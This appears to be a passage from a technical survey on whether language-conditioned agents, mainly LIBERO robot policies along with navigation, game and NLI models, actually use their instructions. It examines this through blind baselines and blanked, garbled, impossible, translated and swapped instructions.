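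Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to show why that is a mistake. They copied each example three times, once for each possible answer, and replaced the premise with the answer, such as the word "Entailment". A model that sees only the hypothesis gets the same sentence with three different answers, so it cannot beat chance. A model that sees both sentences can score 100% by reading one word. Testing the premise alone would expose this trick, so they made a second version with a code word in each sentence, where only the two code words together reveal the answer. Both partial-input baselines fail on this version, even though solving it takes no understanding of the sentences.

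They found a milder case in real data. A model trained on hypotheses alone scored 70.1% on a widely used dataset. When also given the last noun of the premise, the model scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the full premise. In one example, the hypothesis said that a boy was crying and the extra word was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near the word "camera" in the training data were usually smiling.

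LIBERO's Goal suite allows the same kind of shortcut. Only one of its ten instructions mentions cream cheese: "put the cream cheese in the bowl". A policy can choose the correct task from those two words and ignore the rest. Such a policy would put the cream cheese in the bowl even if told to put it on the plate. The blind policy's score of about 10% shows that a policy needs some information from the instruction, but one distinctive word may be enough.

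There could also be visual clues that neither blind policy found. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), a robotics paper that uses LIBERO, notes that each task has its own saved starting states. If the bowl usually started a centimetre further left for one Goal task than for the others, a policy that could detect the difference could beat 10%. Neither blind policy did, which is some evidence against such clues, but to rule them out a designer would have to draw the starting states for all ten tasks from the same distribution.

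Designers sometimes also use blind baselines to filter a dataset, keeping only the examples that the baselines get wrong. Feng and colleagues give the example of SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers chose wrong answers that partial-input and other simple models would mistake for right ones. BERT, a much stronger language model, soon solved it easily with the full input. A robot benchmark filtered against one blind policy might be just as easy for the next generation of policies.

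### When the blind policy succeeds

A high blind score shows that the instruction is unnecessary, but it does not show whether a policy trained with instructions ignores them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested the similar question for language models in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, and concluded that the models do use the context. They took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, then rewrote the context so that the correct answer changed. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer and be wrong every time.

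A model trained on both sentences got about 73% of the rewritten inference examples right, so it was clearly using the premise. But when the original premise left the hypothesis open and the new one implied it, the model was right only 42% of the time, not far above the one in three expected from guessing. The title therefore slightly overstates the result, but it is still true that a model won't necessarily ignore part of its input just because its training data allow it to.

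A policy trained without instructions can pass LIBERO's Object suite, yet π0.5 sometimes carried out the new instructions that Xie and Alanwar gave it there. Policies also differ widely in how much they rely on a redundant instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction at test time. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, still averaged 69.1% on LIBERO, while π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell to 18.5%. The best score achievable without instructions is the same for both policies, so training a separate policy without them could not have predicted which of the two would fail.

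## Navigation agents and game players trained without instructions

LIBERO tests a robot arm in the scenes where it trained, so a policy without instructions can remember which task goes with which layout. Navigation benchmarks usually also test agents in buildings they have never entered, where remembering scenes doesn't help. An agent without instructions can still do well there if the routes are similar to one another.

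### Following directions through a building

In Room-to-Room, a benchmark from 2018, an agent must follow written directions such as "walk past the bar and turn right" through photographs of a real home. It moves between connected viewpoints about two metres apart and succeeds if it stops close enough to the destination.

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, trained the benchmark's original agent several times, each time replacing some of its inputs with zeros. Every version still received its own previous action and a signal for which moves were available, such as whether a wall blocked the way forward. In new houses, the full agent succeeded 19.6% of the time, the version without instructions 16.6%, and a version with neither instructions nor images 17.1%. All three beat the published baseline of 16.3%, set by an agent that picks a random direction and takes up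 to five steps forward, turning right when blocked.

An agent given the instructions but no images had the highest score in new houses, 22.1%. This suggests that the full agent made poor use of the images. It doesn't show that an agent can do without the instructions.

The routes explain why the blind agents did as well as they did. Room-to-Room routes are four to six hops long, always take the shortest path to the goal, and rarely turn left immediately after turning right. An agent that learns these patterns, walks forward for a typical number of steps and stops will sometimes end up near the goal. The network of viewpoints also helps, because it offers only a few moves at each point and prevents the agent from getting stuck on furniture.

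Those figures come from *teacher forcing*, a training method in which the agent always takes the correct next step, whatever it predicted. Thomason and colleagues also tried *student forcing*, in which the agent follows its own predictions and learns how to get back on course. With this method, the agent without instructions succeeded 30.6% of the time in familiar houses, against 38.6% for the full agent. In new houses the figures were 13.3% and 21.8%. The agent without instructions had probably learned where routes in the familiar houses tended to go.

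On Room-to-Room, the score of the agent with neither input fell from 17.1% to 3.2% in new houses when the training method changed. The higher score is more informative because it means an agent can reach at least 17% in new houses without either input.

Thomason and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other tasks. In the first, the agent has to approach the object mentioned in a question, which is a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave in a simulated kitchen. In familiar kitchens, the agent without the question succeeded 35.6% of the time, close to the one in three expected from a skilled agent that picks a target at random. The full agent succeeded 77.7% of the time, so the question clearly mattered. The second task was the navigation part of Embodied Question Answering, where the agent has to find the object a question is about. Starting 30 actions away, the agent without the question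 stopped an average of 4.11 metres from the target, and the full agent 4.17 metres. The blind agent also did as well or better from 10 and 50 actions away. Thomason and colleagues conclude that the full agent was not benefiting from language at all.

A separate test measured question answering by showing the model the last five images on the correct route. A model that never received the question answered 44.2% correctly, compared with 64.0% for the full model and 19.8% for always giving the most common answer. The images probably helped so much because the route ends at the object the question is about. On another dataset, whose designers randomised the arrangement of objects, a model without the question scored 43.5%, barely above the 41.7% for a fixed guess, while the full model scored 88.3%.

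### Removing the network, then changing the routes

*Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) moved the Room-to-Room routes into continuous 3D models of the same homes. The agent moves 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees per action, so a route takes about 56 actions. A rule that picks a random direction and walks straight ahead succeeded only 3% of the time in new houses, because it kept getting stuck on obstacles.

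In new houses, a trained agent still reached 17% without instructions, against 20% for the same agent with them. In familiar houses the scores were 18% and 25%. The network of viewpoints had therefore made the regularities easy to exploit with a hand-written rule, but removing it left the routes unchanged, so a trained agent could still learn their usual shape. Krantz and colleagues' best agent, which had a better architecture and more elaborate training, reached 32% in new houses. That is well above 17%, but they did not train a version of this agent without instructions.

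Ku, Anderson and colleagues (2020) chose routes differently in *Room-Across-Room* because they were concerned that an agent could do well on existing benchmarks while mostly ignoring the language. They picked a sequence of up to five connected rooms, then a random starting point in the first room and a random goal in the last. The route is the shortest one that passes through those rooms in order, which is often not the shortest route overall. In choosing which routes to keep, they favoured indirect ones and those that visit rarely used viewpoints.

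As a result, 44.5% of the routes are not the shortest way to the goal, and their lengths vary much more than those in Room-to-Room. Ku and colleagues measured the effect with an agent that receives the correct first step, then goes straight for an average number of steps. It succeeded 27.2% of the time on Room-to-Room, more than Thomason and colleagues' full agent, but only 13.7% on Room-Across-Room.

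They also trained agents with and without instructions. The table shows success rates in new houses.

| Benchmark | With instructions | Without instructions | Simple or random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room, teacher forcing | 19.6% | 16.6% | 16.3% |
| Room-to-Room, student forcing | 21.8% | 13.3% | 16.3% |
| Continuous version | 20% | 17% | 3% |
| Room-Across-Room | 22–23% | 7.8% | 8.8% |

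On Room-Across-Room, the agent without instructions did slightly worse than a random walk. Poor navigation alone could explain a score this low, but the routes were also designed to be hard to guess. From a given starting point, the goal could be in many different rooms and the route could be indirect. The agent with instructions but no images scored 16–18%, so the words were useful even without a view of the house. Ku and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "turn left" and "go upstairs" narrow down the available moves.

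The small gains these early agents got from language are a poor guide to what later agents can do. Krantz and colleagues list three agents that had reached 43–51% on Room-to-Room's test houses by 2020. Corrected for a blind ceiling of 17%, 51% becomes about 41%, and the original agent's 19.6% becomes about 3%. The true ceiling may be higher, which would lower both corrected figures. Still, instructions can matter far more in Room-to-Room's new houses than in LIBERO, where a policy could average 75% without them.

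### Video games with many things to do

Open-world video games offer a player many possible goals at once. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that plays such games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. SIMA learned by imitating people and follows short instructions such as "collect carbon" or "go to your ship". The tests cover 1,485 tasks in seven environments, four of them commercial games.

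Abi Raad and colleagues also trained and tested a version of SIMA without language. It performed very poorly, and the gap was statistically significant in every comparison. On a separate set of tasks from the space exploration game No Man's Sky, it succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 34% for SIMA and 60% for experienced human players. The researchers conclude that SIMA uses language and that the tasks test whether it does.

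The first conclusion is well supported. The second is mostly right, but 11% is about a third of SIMA's score, so an agent could complete some tasks without instructions. For example, one task was "walk forward", which an agent that copies ordinary play will often do anyway. The blind agent also did relatively better in some environments than in others. Abi Raad and colleagues trained other agents that received instructions but had no practice at acting in the environment where they were tested. These "almost always" beat the blind agent, so in at least one environment the blind agent's practice helped it at least as much as instructions helped the others.

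The game worlds don't reveal the goal, partly because they contain hundreds of objects and many ways to use them, and partly because of how the tasks are chosen. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example of a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, where an agent could work out without reading the instruction that it should cut the carrot. They recommend testing several instructions from the same starting point. Some of their tasks also include distractor objects, and an agent that touches one fails immediately, even if it would have followed the instruction later. Human judges likewise fail an agent that does something irrelevant first. These rules prevent an agent from succeeding by trying things until it happens on the goal. In other tests, the agent gets a new instruction partway through a task and has to switch to it.

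The best possible score without instructions may be much higher than 11% if the test uses each starting point for only one task. But SIMA was trained on many different tasks in these worlds, so its scores would still be evidence of instruction following.

SIMA also amplifies the effect of the instruction as it plays, a technique called *classifier-free guidance*. At each step it calculates its preferences among actions with the instruction and without it, then exaggerates the difference:

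$$\pi_{\text{CFG}} = \pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) + \lambda\,\big[\pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) - \pi(\text{image}, \cdot)\big]$$

λ sets how strongly to exaggerate the difference between the two sets of preferences. When the scene alone determines what to do, the two sets should be nearly the same, so the correction is close to zero. In three research environments, SIMA did noticeably worse with λ set to zero, but still significantly better than the version trained without language. Training had therefore already made SIMA depend on instructions, and the technique strengthened that dependence.

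*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that a successor to SIMA based on Google's Gemini model roughly doubled the original's average success rate. The paper mainly compares the new agent with the first SIMA, human players and Gemini models not trained on gameplay. All of them receive the instruction, so the improvement could come from better motor skills, better use of language or both.

Without training on gameplay, Gemini Pro succeeded on only 7.0% of tasks and the smaller Flash-Lite on 3.2%. These models can understand an instruction like "gather wood", but they are bad at controlling a game character. On No Man's Sky, the version of the first SIMA that received no instructions had the opposite problem, since it had learned to play but had no information about which task to do.

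SIMA 2's training and tests also include features that make the goal harder to guess. For part of the training, people started from random points in a game and suggested several tasks a player could do from there. Some tests give the agent a series of instructions, each after it finishes the previous one, and it must complete them all. Others limit how much the agent may do after finishing, so it cannot carry on with whatever usually comes next.

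### Text adventures played in code

Text adventures such as *Zork I* describe the player's surroundings in words, and the player types commands such as "open trap door". In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested whether these games require reading. They replaced each description and command with a fixed string of random numbers, so even two descriptions that differed by one word received unrelated codes.

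The agent learned by trial and error to estimate how many points each available command would lead to. Replacing the games' text with codes would make them close to unplayable for a person, but the agent earned an average of 25% of the possible points across twelve games with codes and 21% with the real text. *Zork I* was the only game where the codes lowered its final score.

The agent could manage with codes in place of text because it was trained and scored on the same game. It played each game for 100,000 steps, the game mostly responded the same way each time, and the software supplied a list of valid commands. The agent could therefore memorise which command worked in which situation. It still had to tell situations apart, and its score fell to 12% when the description gave only the current location's name. Varying the random events between episodes lowered the scores to about 17%,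 but the agent given text and the agent given codes still did about equally well.

The meaning of the text helped more when agents moved to a new game. Yao and colleagues took the text representations that agents had learned on *Zork I* and used them to train on *Zork III*. One agent had received extra training to make its representations capture how commands change the game. It scored about 1 point out of 7 after 10,000 steps, while agents trained on *Zork III* from scratch scored about 0.4 after 100,000 steps. The agent that used codes instead of text scored about 0.3.

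*Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022), a reply published the following year, argued that agents need both to remember what they have seen and to understand the text. Gu and colleagues kept the ordinary text and added a code for the player's location and the latest description of every place visited. This helped the agent remember, for example, that it had seen a lantern in another room. The average score on six games rose from 28% to 36%. When they removed the part of the network that reads text and left only the codes, the score fell to 21%. Even a code for the exact state of the game gave only 22% without the text. They concluded that the meaning of text matters when there are very many possible situations and commands.

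Their own table complicates that conclusion, because the earlier agent that used only codes scored 34% on the same six games. Neither that agent nor the one that scored 21% had access to the meaning of words, so meaning cannot explain the difference between them. Gu and colleagues point out that the earlier agent had separate codes for the latest message, the player's possessions and the location. Two situations with the same possessions therefore shared part of their code, and the agent could apply what it learned in one to the other. A single code for the whole state gives no such overlap. The fall to 21% shows that an agent benefits from recognising similar situations, which it can do with text or with a much cruder scheme.

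These experiments also support a narrower claim than the ones on robots and navigation. The text in a text adventure describes the scene rather than giving an instruction from a principal, and the goal in every episode is to earn points. The results show that an agent can score well in a game it has practised without understanding the descriptions, but not whether it would follow a request to do something else. The LIBERO experiment that replaced the instruction with "Task 5" comes closer to testing this, because it removed the meaning of the goal and left the scene intact.

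### Games that never state the goal

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes puzzle games on a coloured grid whose designers deliberately don't tell the player the rules or how to win. The player has to explore, guess the goal and then reach it. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers keep the games' descriptive names secret so that they don't give away the goal. The designers also checked that random play would not complete the later levels, even in a million steps.

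Players score higher when they take fewer actions. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on an agent for these games, explains that an agent earns full credit for a level if it finishes in as many actions as first-time human players, slightly more if it takes fewer, and nothing if it doesn't finish.

The Foundation reported in spring 2026 that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% as of March. The AI figure is already out of date for the 25 public games. *Witness* (2026), a September paper on puzzle environments, cites a work whose title gives a score of about 99% on those games for leading models with the right harness, the software that connects a model to a game. The Foundation has a stricter criterion for beating the benchmark, which requires an AI system to match human efficiency on private games it has never seen.

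A perfect score on the private games would not be evidence that a player follows instructions. Each game has one way to win, and the player must discover it, so the test should reward inferring the goal from the surroundings. A very capable player might still ignore a principal who asked it to stop halfway or to arrange the pieces in some other pattern. A low score would not suggest disobedience either, because the player received no instructions.

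Telling the player the rules would not make such a game a test of instruction following. *DiG-bench* (2026), a collection of text-based discovery games, compares progress with and without the rules, which can help separate the difficulty of working out a game from the difficulty of playing it. But if the rules always specify the same goal, an agent that has already learned to win can ignore them and score just as well.

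## Trained robot policies given blank, garbled or impossible instructions

Researchers test whether a trained policy such as π0 uses its instructions by changing the instruction, keeping the scene the same, and checking whether the robot still completes the original task. Some delete the instruction, while others replace it with nonsense, ask for something impossible or reword it.

If a robot still succeeds after researchers remove or change words in its instruction, it did not need those words. If it fails, it may have relied on the instruction to choose its task, or the unfamiliar input may have made it malfunction even in a scene where it could have chosen the right task by sight.

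### Blank instructions

*Blanking* means testing a policy without an instruction after it was trained with instructions. Fang and colleagues tested three VLAs this way, using the versions the developers released for LIBERO. The table gives success rates with the original instruction and with none.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, original | OpenVLA-OFT, blank | π0.5, original | π0.5, blank | π0, original | π0, blank |
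|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 83.2% | 98.8% | 68.2% | 96.8% | 28.0% |
| Object | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 56.6% | 98.8% | 26.8% |
| Long | 94.5% | 85.0% | 92.4% | 71.6% | 85.2% | 15.6% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 10.0% | 98.0% | 10.2% | 95.8% | 3.4% |
| Average | 97.1% | 69.1% | 96.9% | 51.7% | 94.2% | 18.5% |

With blank instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scores close to the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions, except on Spatial, where that policy reached 90.2%. The same OpenVLA-OFT network handled all four suites. It needed the instruction on Goal but did almost as well without it on Object, so it does not ignore language altogether.

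π0 behaved very differently. It fell to 26.8% on Object, where the scene is enough to identify the task, so missing information cannot explain the fall. Either π0 had learned to take its task from the words even though the scene would have done, or the empty instruction disrupted it.

The Goal scores help to separate these explanations. All ten Goal tasks share a scene, and a blank instruction is the same for all of them, so the robot's behaviour cannot depend on which task the program is checking for. If the robot completes task g with probability q(g), its average score is

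$$S_{\text{blank}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{g=1}^{10} q(g)$$

If a policy completes at most one task per episode, its chances of completing each of the ten tasks add up to its chance of completing any of them, so ten times the score estimates how often it does so. That estimate is about 100% for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Without an instruction, they apparently still completed some familiar task in nearly every episode, though usually not the one being scored. The estimate for π0 is 34%, so it completed none of the ten tasks in about two thirds of episodes. A policy that only lacked information about its task would have picked one and finished it, so the blank instruction must have disrupted π0. The scores don't show whether the arm froze, wavered between tasks or moved badly.

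Fang and colleagues write that all three policies keep high performance without language, which is hard to reconcile with π0's 18.5%. Their evidence for π0.5 is stronger. They recorded where it tried to grasp in 50 trials on scenes based on the Spatial suite. With no instruction, its grasps still clustered mainly around the object from the scene's own task. Xie and Alanwar compared OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 and concluded that the training recipe determines how much a policy ignores a redundant instruction.

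The score of a policy trained without instructions therefore describes the benchmark, while a blanked policy's score depends on what the scene reveals, how much the policy relied on words, and how well it copes with an input it has never seen. If π0 were the only policy tested, its blank scores would wrongly suggest that Object depends heavily on language.

Deleting the instruction from some training episodes could make blank instructions familiar to the policy, but it also changes the policy being tested. After Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 this way, it was more likely to do the task associated with the scene when the instruction named a different one.

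Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier blanking test in *LIBERO-Plus*, a study of how robot policies cope with changes to their inputs. They report that without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success stayed about the same on Object and fell significantly only on Long, and they suggest that long tasks force the policy to attend to language. The reported result cannot be right for Goal, where a policy without the instruction can hardly beat 10% success. Fang and colleagues found that success collapsed on Goal and fell only modestly on Long, so Fei and colleagues may have confused the two suites. Either way, their explanation about long tasks has little support.

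### Nonsense and random sentences

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a modified version of LIBERO, replaced the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx" and "fdsgfdsgsd". The robot still picked up the salad dressing and put it in the basket, with nearly the same movements as before. The paper concludes that the policy relies on what it sees and on memorised movements, and ignores the words.

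The result is striking, but the paper illustrates it with a single task and gives no success rate. The task also comes from the Object suite, so the same policy might still need a meaningful instruction on the Goal suite.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested garbled instructions on four policies, two of them *world-action models*, which predict future camera images as well as movements. One condition replaced nouns in the instruction, and another replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence. Both conditions still scored the policies on the original task. Random sentences lowered the success of all four policies on every LIBERO suite tested. On RoboTwin 2.0, both changes lowered every policy's success, with or without randomised scenes.

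The four policies' sensitivity to words does not make RoboTwin a test of instruction following, because Chen and colleagues' small policy did as well there without language as with it. The four policies were responding to words they could have done without, which may even be a point in their favour.

Giving a robot an instruction with the wrong noun is different from giving it a blank one, because the wrong noun may name something else in the scene. A robot that then fails the original task may be following the new instruction. Researchers would have to record what it did instead to find out.

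### Impossible instructions

A policy that reads its instruction ought to behave differently when the instruction asks for something impossible. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, built a benchmark called ICBench on this idea. They changed a few words in 30 instructions from LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Goal suites so that the request no longer fitted the scene. There are four kinds of change:

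- a wrong description of the object to move, such as "white bowl" when the only bowls are black
- a wrong description of the destination, such as "black plate"
- both of these at once
- an impossible spatial relation, such as putting the wine bottle under the cabinet instead of on it

The program still checks for the original task, so success under an impossible instruction counts against the policy. Zhang and colleagues define a *linguistic grounding score* as the success rate with the normal instruction minus the success rate with the impossible one. A policy that always stops or fails when the request is impossible gets a score equal to its normal success rate, while one that ignores the change scores about zero.

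Zhang and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and π0, with 50 attempts for each version of each task. On the Spatial and Object suites, the policies completed the original task in 88% to 100% of attempts despite the impossible instruction. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.8% of attempts on Object with both descriptions wrong, versus 98.4% with the correct instruction. The largest effect was on π0 in the Goal suite, where an impossible spatial relation lowered success from 95.8% to 76.4%. They also describe a real robot arm running π0 that often put a blue cube in a drawer after a request that didn't fit the scene, but they give no success rates.

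Zhang and colleagues call the problem *linguistic blindness* and say that language plays only a limited role in what these policies do, but their Goal results do not support such a broad claim. The three policies succeeded 76% to 98% of the time on Goal with impossible instructions, but only 3% to 10% of the time with no instruction. They must therefore have been using the words that the impossible instructions left unchanged. In "put the wine bottle under the cabinet", the words "wine bottle" and "cabinet" are still enough to pick out one of the ten tasks. The policies apparently recognised the task from such words and ignored "under".

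Recognising a request by its nouns is still a serious fault, because the robot will sometimes do the opposite of what the user wants. But it is a different fault from ignoring the instruction, and it probably calls for different training.

It is also unclear what the robot should have done. A person asked for the white bowl when only black bowls are in sight might ask for clarification, do nothing, or assume the speaker misspoke and bring a black one. LIBERO's demonstrations only show people carrying out possible requests, so they give a policy no examples of refusing. A policy could detect the contradiction and still proceed, because it has only been trained to carry out instructions.

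A high grounding score can be misleading too. If blanking the instruction counted as one of the changes, π0 would score 72 points on Object, far above any policy's score for an impossible instruction. Much of that could come from the policy malfunctioning, since any drop in success raises the score.

### Rewording the instruction

Paraphrase tests reword the instruction without changing its meaning. When the scene identifies the task, a policy that does equally well with the new wording may be following both versions or ignoring both, and the test cannot show which.

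Zhou and colleagues tested mild paraphrases, such as "grab the salad dressing and set it in the basket". These had almost no effect in their results, although they write in their introduction that VLAs are severely sensitive to even minimal rewording. π0.5 scored 97% on Goal and 93% on Long with both wordings, 98% and 97% on Spatial, and 98% and 96% on Object. The policy they call OpenVLA also stayed within three points of its original score on every suite. They report that π0's average on Object fell from 98% to 90%, but the ten task scores they list for the paraphrases average 97%.

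On Object, this stability is weak evidence of instruction following, because OpenVLA-OFT was just as stable there with no instruction. It is stronger evidence on Goal, where π0.5 needs the instruction and so must have recognised the task in its new wording. However, the salad dressing example keeps the names of both objects, so a policy that looked only for those names would pass.

Fei and colleagues made larger changes, using a language model to add irrelevant details, describe objects indirectly or reword the request to require reasoning. In one version, "Push the plate to the front of the stove" became "propel the flat surface used for holding food" towards the cooking controls. Success rates fell by an average of 25 percentage points across ten policies. OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 26.8%, π0 from 94.2% to 61.0% and OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1% to 81.5%.

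The paper considers three reasons why OpenVLA-OFT might lose so little performance: it understands language well, it picks out keywords, or it mostly ignores the instruction. The paper rejects the keyword explanation because some of the reworded instructions replaced the keywords. It favours the last explanation because of the test with blank instructions, and even states that models tend to ignore instructions completely.

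OpenVLA-OFT's own score is evidence against that. The test drew equal numbers of cases from the four LIBERO suites, whose blind ceilings average 75%. If the cases covered the tasks in each suite evenly, a score of 81.5% means OpenVLA-OFT was getting useful information from at least some of the reworded instructions. Keywords could still explain much of this, since many of the rewordings kept them.

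How much rewording lowers a policy's success also depends on who writes the paraphrases. π0 averaged about 90% with Zhou and colleagues' paraphrases and 61% with Fei and colleagues'. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compares open robot policies and includes a separate set of paraphrases, LIBERO-Para, on which success ranged from 51% to 82%. The paper warns against treating any one such score as a general measure of language robustness. The policy with the best average on LIBERO-Plus, which mostly tests changes to what the robot sees, came fourth on LIBERO-Para.

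### Instructions in other languages

Translating an instruction keeps its meaning but changes nearly all its words. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to put LIBERO's instructions into nine languages, then gave them to OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which had been fine-tuned on the English versions. To check the translations, they translated them back into English. The policies' predictions for these back-translated instructions matched those for the originals 98% to 99% of the time.

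OpenVLA-OFT averaged 97.1% in English, but only 50.8% (Arabic) to 65.3% (French) in other languages. π0.5 fell from 96.9% to between 55.4% and 61.2%. Dong and colleagues summarise the loss as 30% to 50%, but it varied widely between suites. On Goal, both policies did little better than a robot that picks one of the ten tasks at random. The table compares this with the results for impossible and blank instructions.

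| Instruction on the Goal suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 97.9% | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Impossible English | 90–98% | 90–94% | 76–90% |
| Translated | 6–15% | 11–17% | not tested |
| Blank | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.4% |

These policies thus did far better with an English sentence that contradicts the scene than with a correct sentence in French or Chinese. This fits the idea that they recognise familiar English words. It also shows that a policy may be unable to act on instructions in other languages even if the pretrained vision-language model inside it can interpret them.

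On the other three suites, OpenVLA-OFT did worse with translated instructions than with none. It scored 49% to 64% on Spatial, where Fang and colleagues measured 83.2% with a blank instruction. On Object and Long, it also scored lower in all nine languages than with a blank instruction. The two teams may have used slightly different versions of the policy, but the gap on Spatial is large. If the only problem were missing information, instructions the policy couldn't understand should have been no worse than blank ones. The unfamiliar text seems to have interfered with a choice that the policy could otherwise make by sight.

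OpenVLA-OFT averaged about 64% in French, Spanish and Portuguese and 51% in Arabic, but it scored no more than 15% on the Goal suite in any of these languages. Most of the gap between Arabic and the other three came from suites where the instruction is redundant. Ranking the languages by average success would therefore mainly show which ones disrupt the policy least.

Dong and colleagues also looked at when the instruction matters during an episode. At each step, they calculated how sensitive the robot's next movement was to small changes in the network's representation of the words, and divided this by its sensitivity to small changes in the representation of the images. The ratio varied from step to step, and tended to be high where a translation changed the network's internal state most.

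They then examined 100 failures and noted the first stage at which each went irrecoverably wrong. In 53 cases this happened while the robot was moving towards the target, and in another 18 while it was grasping it. One would expect the instruction to matter most in these early stages, since later images show which task is under way.

The translated instructions were of some use to π0.5. At the steps most sensitive to language, Dong and colleagues shifted the model's internal state towards states recorded at similar moments in English training episodes. Its average rose to between 80% and 82%, above the 75% possible without instructions. Unless the recorded episodes revealed the task, the model must have been extracting some information from the translations without turning it into the right movements.

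### One arrangement described in two ways

Some rewordings keep familiar English words but change how they fit together. Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026), in *Same Goal, Different Words*, tested three world-action models on such sentences in simulated tabletop scenes. In one task, one instruction was to move a mustard bottle so that the bottle was to the right of a box of raisins. Another described the same result, but was worded as moving the bottle so that the box was to the left of the bottle.

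The study covers 12 goals in four scenes, each with eight starting positions. Abbas and colleagues reset the scene to the same state before trying each of three wordings, for 864 episodes in total. The robots achieved the requested arrangement 12.2 percentage points less often when the instruction described it from the other object's side (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 15.4 points). For the mustard bottle, success fell from 20 of 24 attempts to 2 of 24.

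A policy that ignored its instructions would have scored equally well with both wordings, apart from chance. These policies clearly responded to the sentence but often misinterpreted it. A fall in score in a case like this is good evidence that a policy uses its instructions, because ordinary wording is less likely to cause a malfunction than an empty or foreign sentence.

The average also hides effects in opposite directions. In the scene with a cube and a bowl, the two wordings had equal results overall, but one model never got the cube behind the bowl with the first wording and did so in seven of eight attempts with the second. This does not necessarily show better understanding, because in at least one of those attempts the robot left the cube where it was and moved the bowl in front of the cube. The program counted this as a success because it checked only where the objects ended up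 relative to each other.

To find the source of the misunderstandings, Abbas and colleagues tested the policies' language models separately. They asked each model which object to move, which object to place it near and what the final arrangement should be. The language model used by a policy called FLUX 3 Action answered correctly for all ten goals with the first wording, but for only four with the second. For the other six, it reversed the relation, so that "right" became "left". This may explain some of FLUX's failures, although the robot might also misapply an instruction that its language model interprets correctly.

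## Trained robot policies given a different instruction in the same scene

A *swapped instruction* asks for a different task that the robot could do in the same, unchanged scene. Unlike a blank or impossible instruction, it has a clear correct response, so it is the most direct test of whether a policy does what it is asked. Suppose a table holds alphabet soup, tomato sauce and a basket, and in every demonstration with this layout the soup went into the basket. The instruction now asks for the tomato sauce. A robot that puts the sauce in the basket has almost certainly used the instruction, because its training in this scene only showed the soup being moved. A robot that puts the soup in the basket has repeated the demonstrated task. If the robot does neither, the result is harder to interpret, since it may have misunderstood the request, wavered between the two cans or dropped the right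 one.

An ordinary success rate counts the last two outcomes as the same failure. To tell them apart, the program has to check whether the policy completed the task originally paired with the scene, as well as the instructed one.

### Swaps between practised tasks

Xie and Alanwar ran this test on LIBERO as part of a study with 21,350 episodes for OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 for π0.5. Each swapped episode began from a saved starting state of one task, but the robot received the instruction for another task possible in the same scene. The program checked the goal conditions of every task, stopped the episode when the robot completed any task, and recorded which one. Each scene in the Goal suite allowed nine swaps, and each scene in the Object suite allowed five. The Spatial suite allowed none, because all ten of its tasks have the same goal conditions.

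On Goal, both policies completed the instructed task in 97% of swapped episodes. On Object, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 0 to 1% of them and the scene's own task in 97 to 100%, while π0.5 completed the instructed task in 28%, the scene's own task in 30% and neither in 42%.

These OpenVLA-OFT results come from versions trained on one suite each, but a single version trained on all four suites showed the same pattern. It followed 98% of swapped instructions on Goal and none on Object. One network can therefore follow instructions in one scene and ignore them in another, even without separate training for each suite.

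The Goal result adds little, because all ten Goal tasks share a scene and swapping their instructions is almost the same as running the ordinary test, on which OpenVLA-OFT scores about 98%. The swap does rule out the possibility that the policy identified the task from small differences between the saved starting states, since swapping the instructions would then have lowered its score.

Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues repeated the Goal swaps with a range of VLAs in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026). Each completed the requested task in 76% to 99% of episodes, and none ever did the task the starting state came from.

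The training demonstrations also covered the swapped instructions in the Object suite, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", but only in scenes with a different assortment of groceries on the table. In the Goal suite, every instruction had demonstrations in the test scene itself.

Xie and Alanwar suggest that a policy relies on the instruction to the extent that it adds information the scene lacks. They acknowledge that this rests on a comparison of three benchmark suites. They also acknowledge that a policy kept following instructions even after they trained it on images in which a coloured square identified each task.

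### Damaged instructions and a default task

Xie and Alanwar also damaged the swapped instructions to see how much of the sentence the policies needed. The table gives the share of Goal episodes in which the robot completed the instructed task.

| Instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
| 30% of words deleted | 67% | 77% |
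| Gibberish or nothing | 10–13% | 7–12% |

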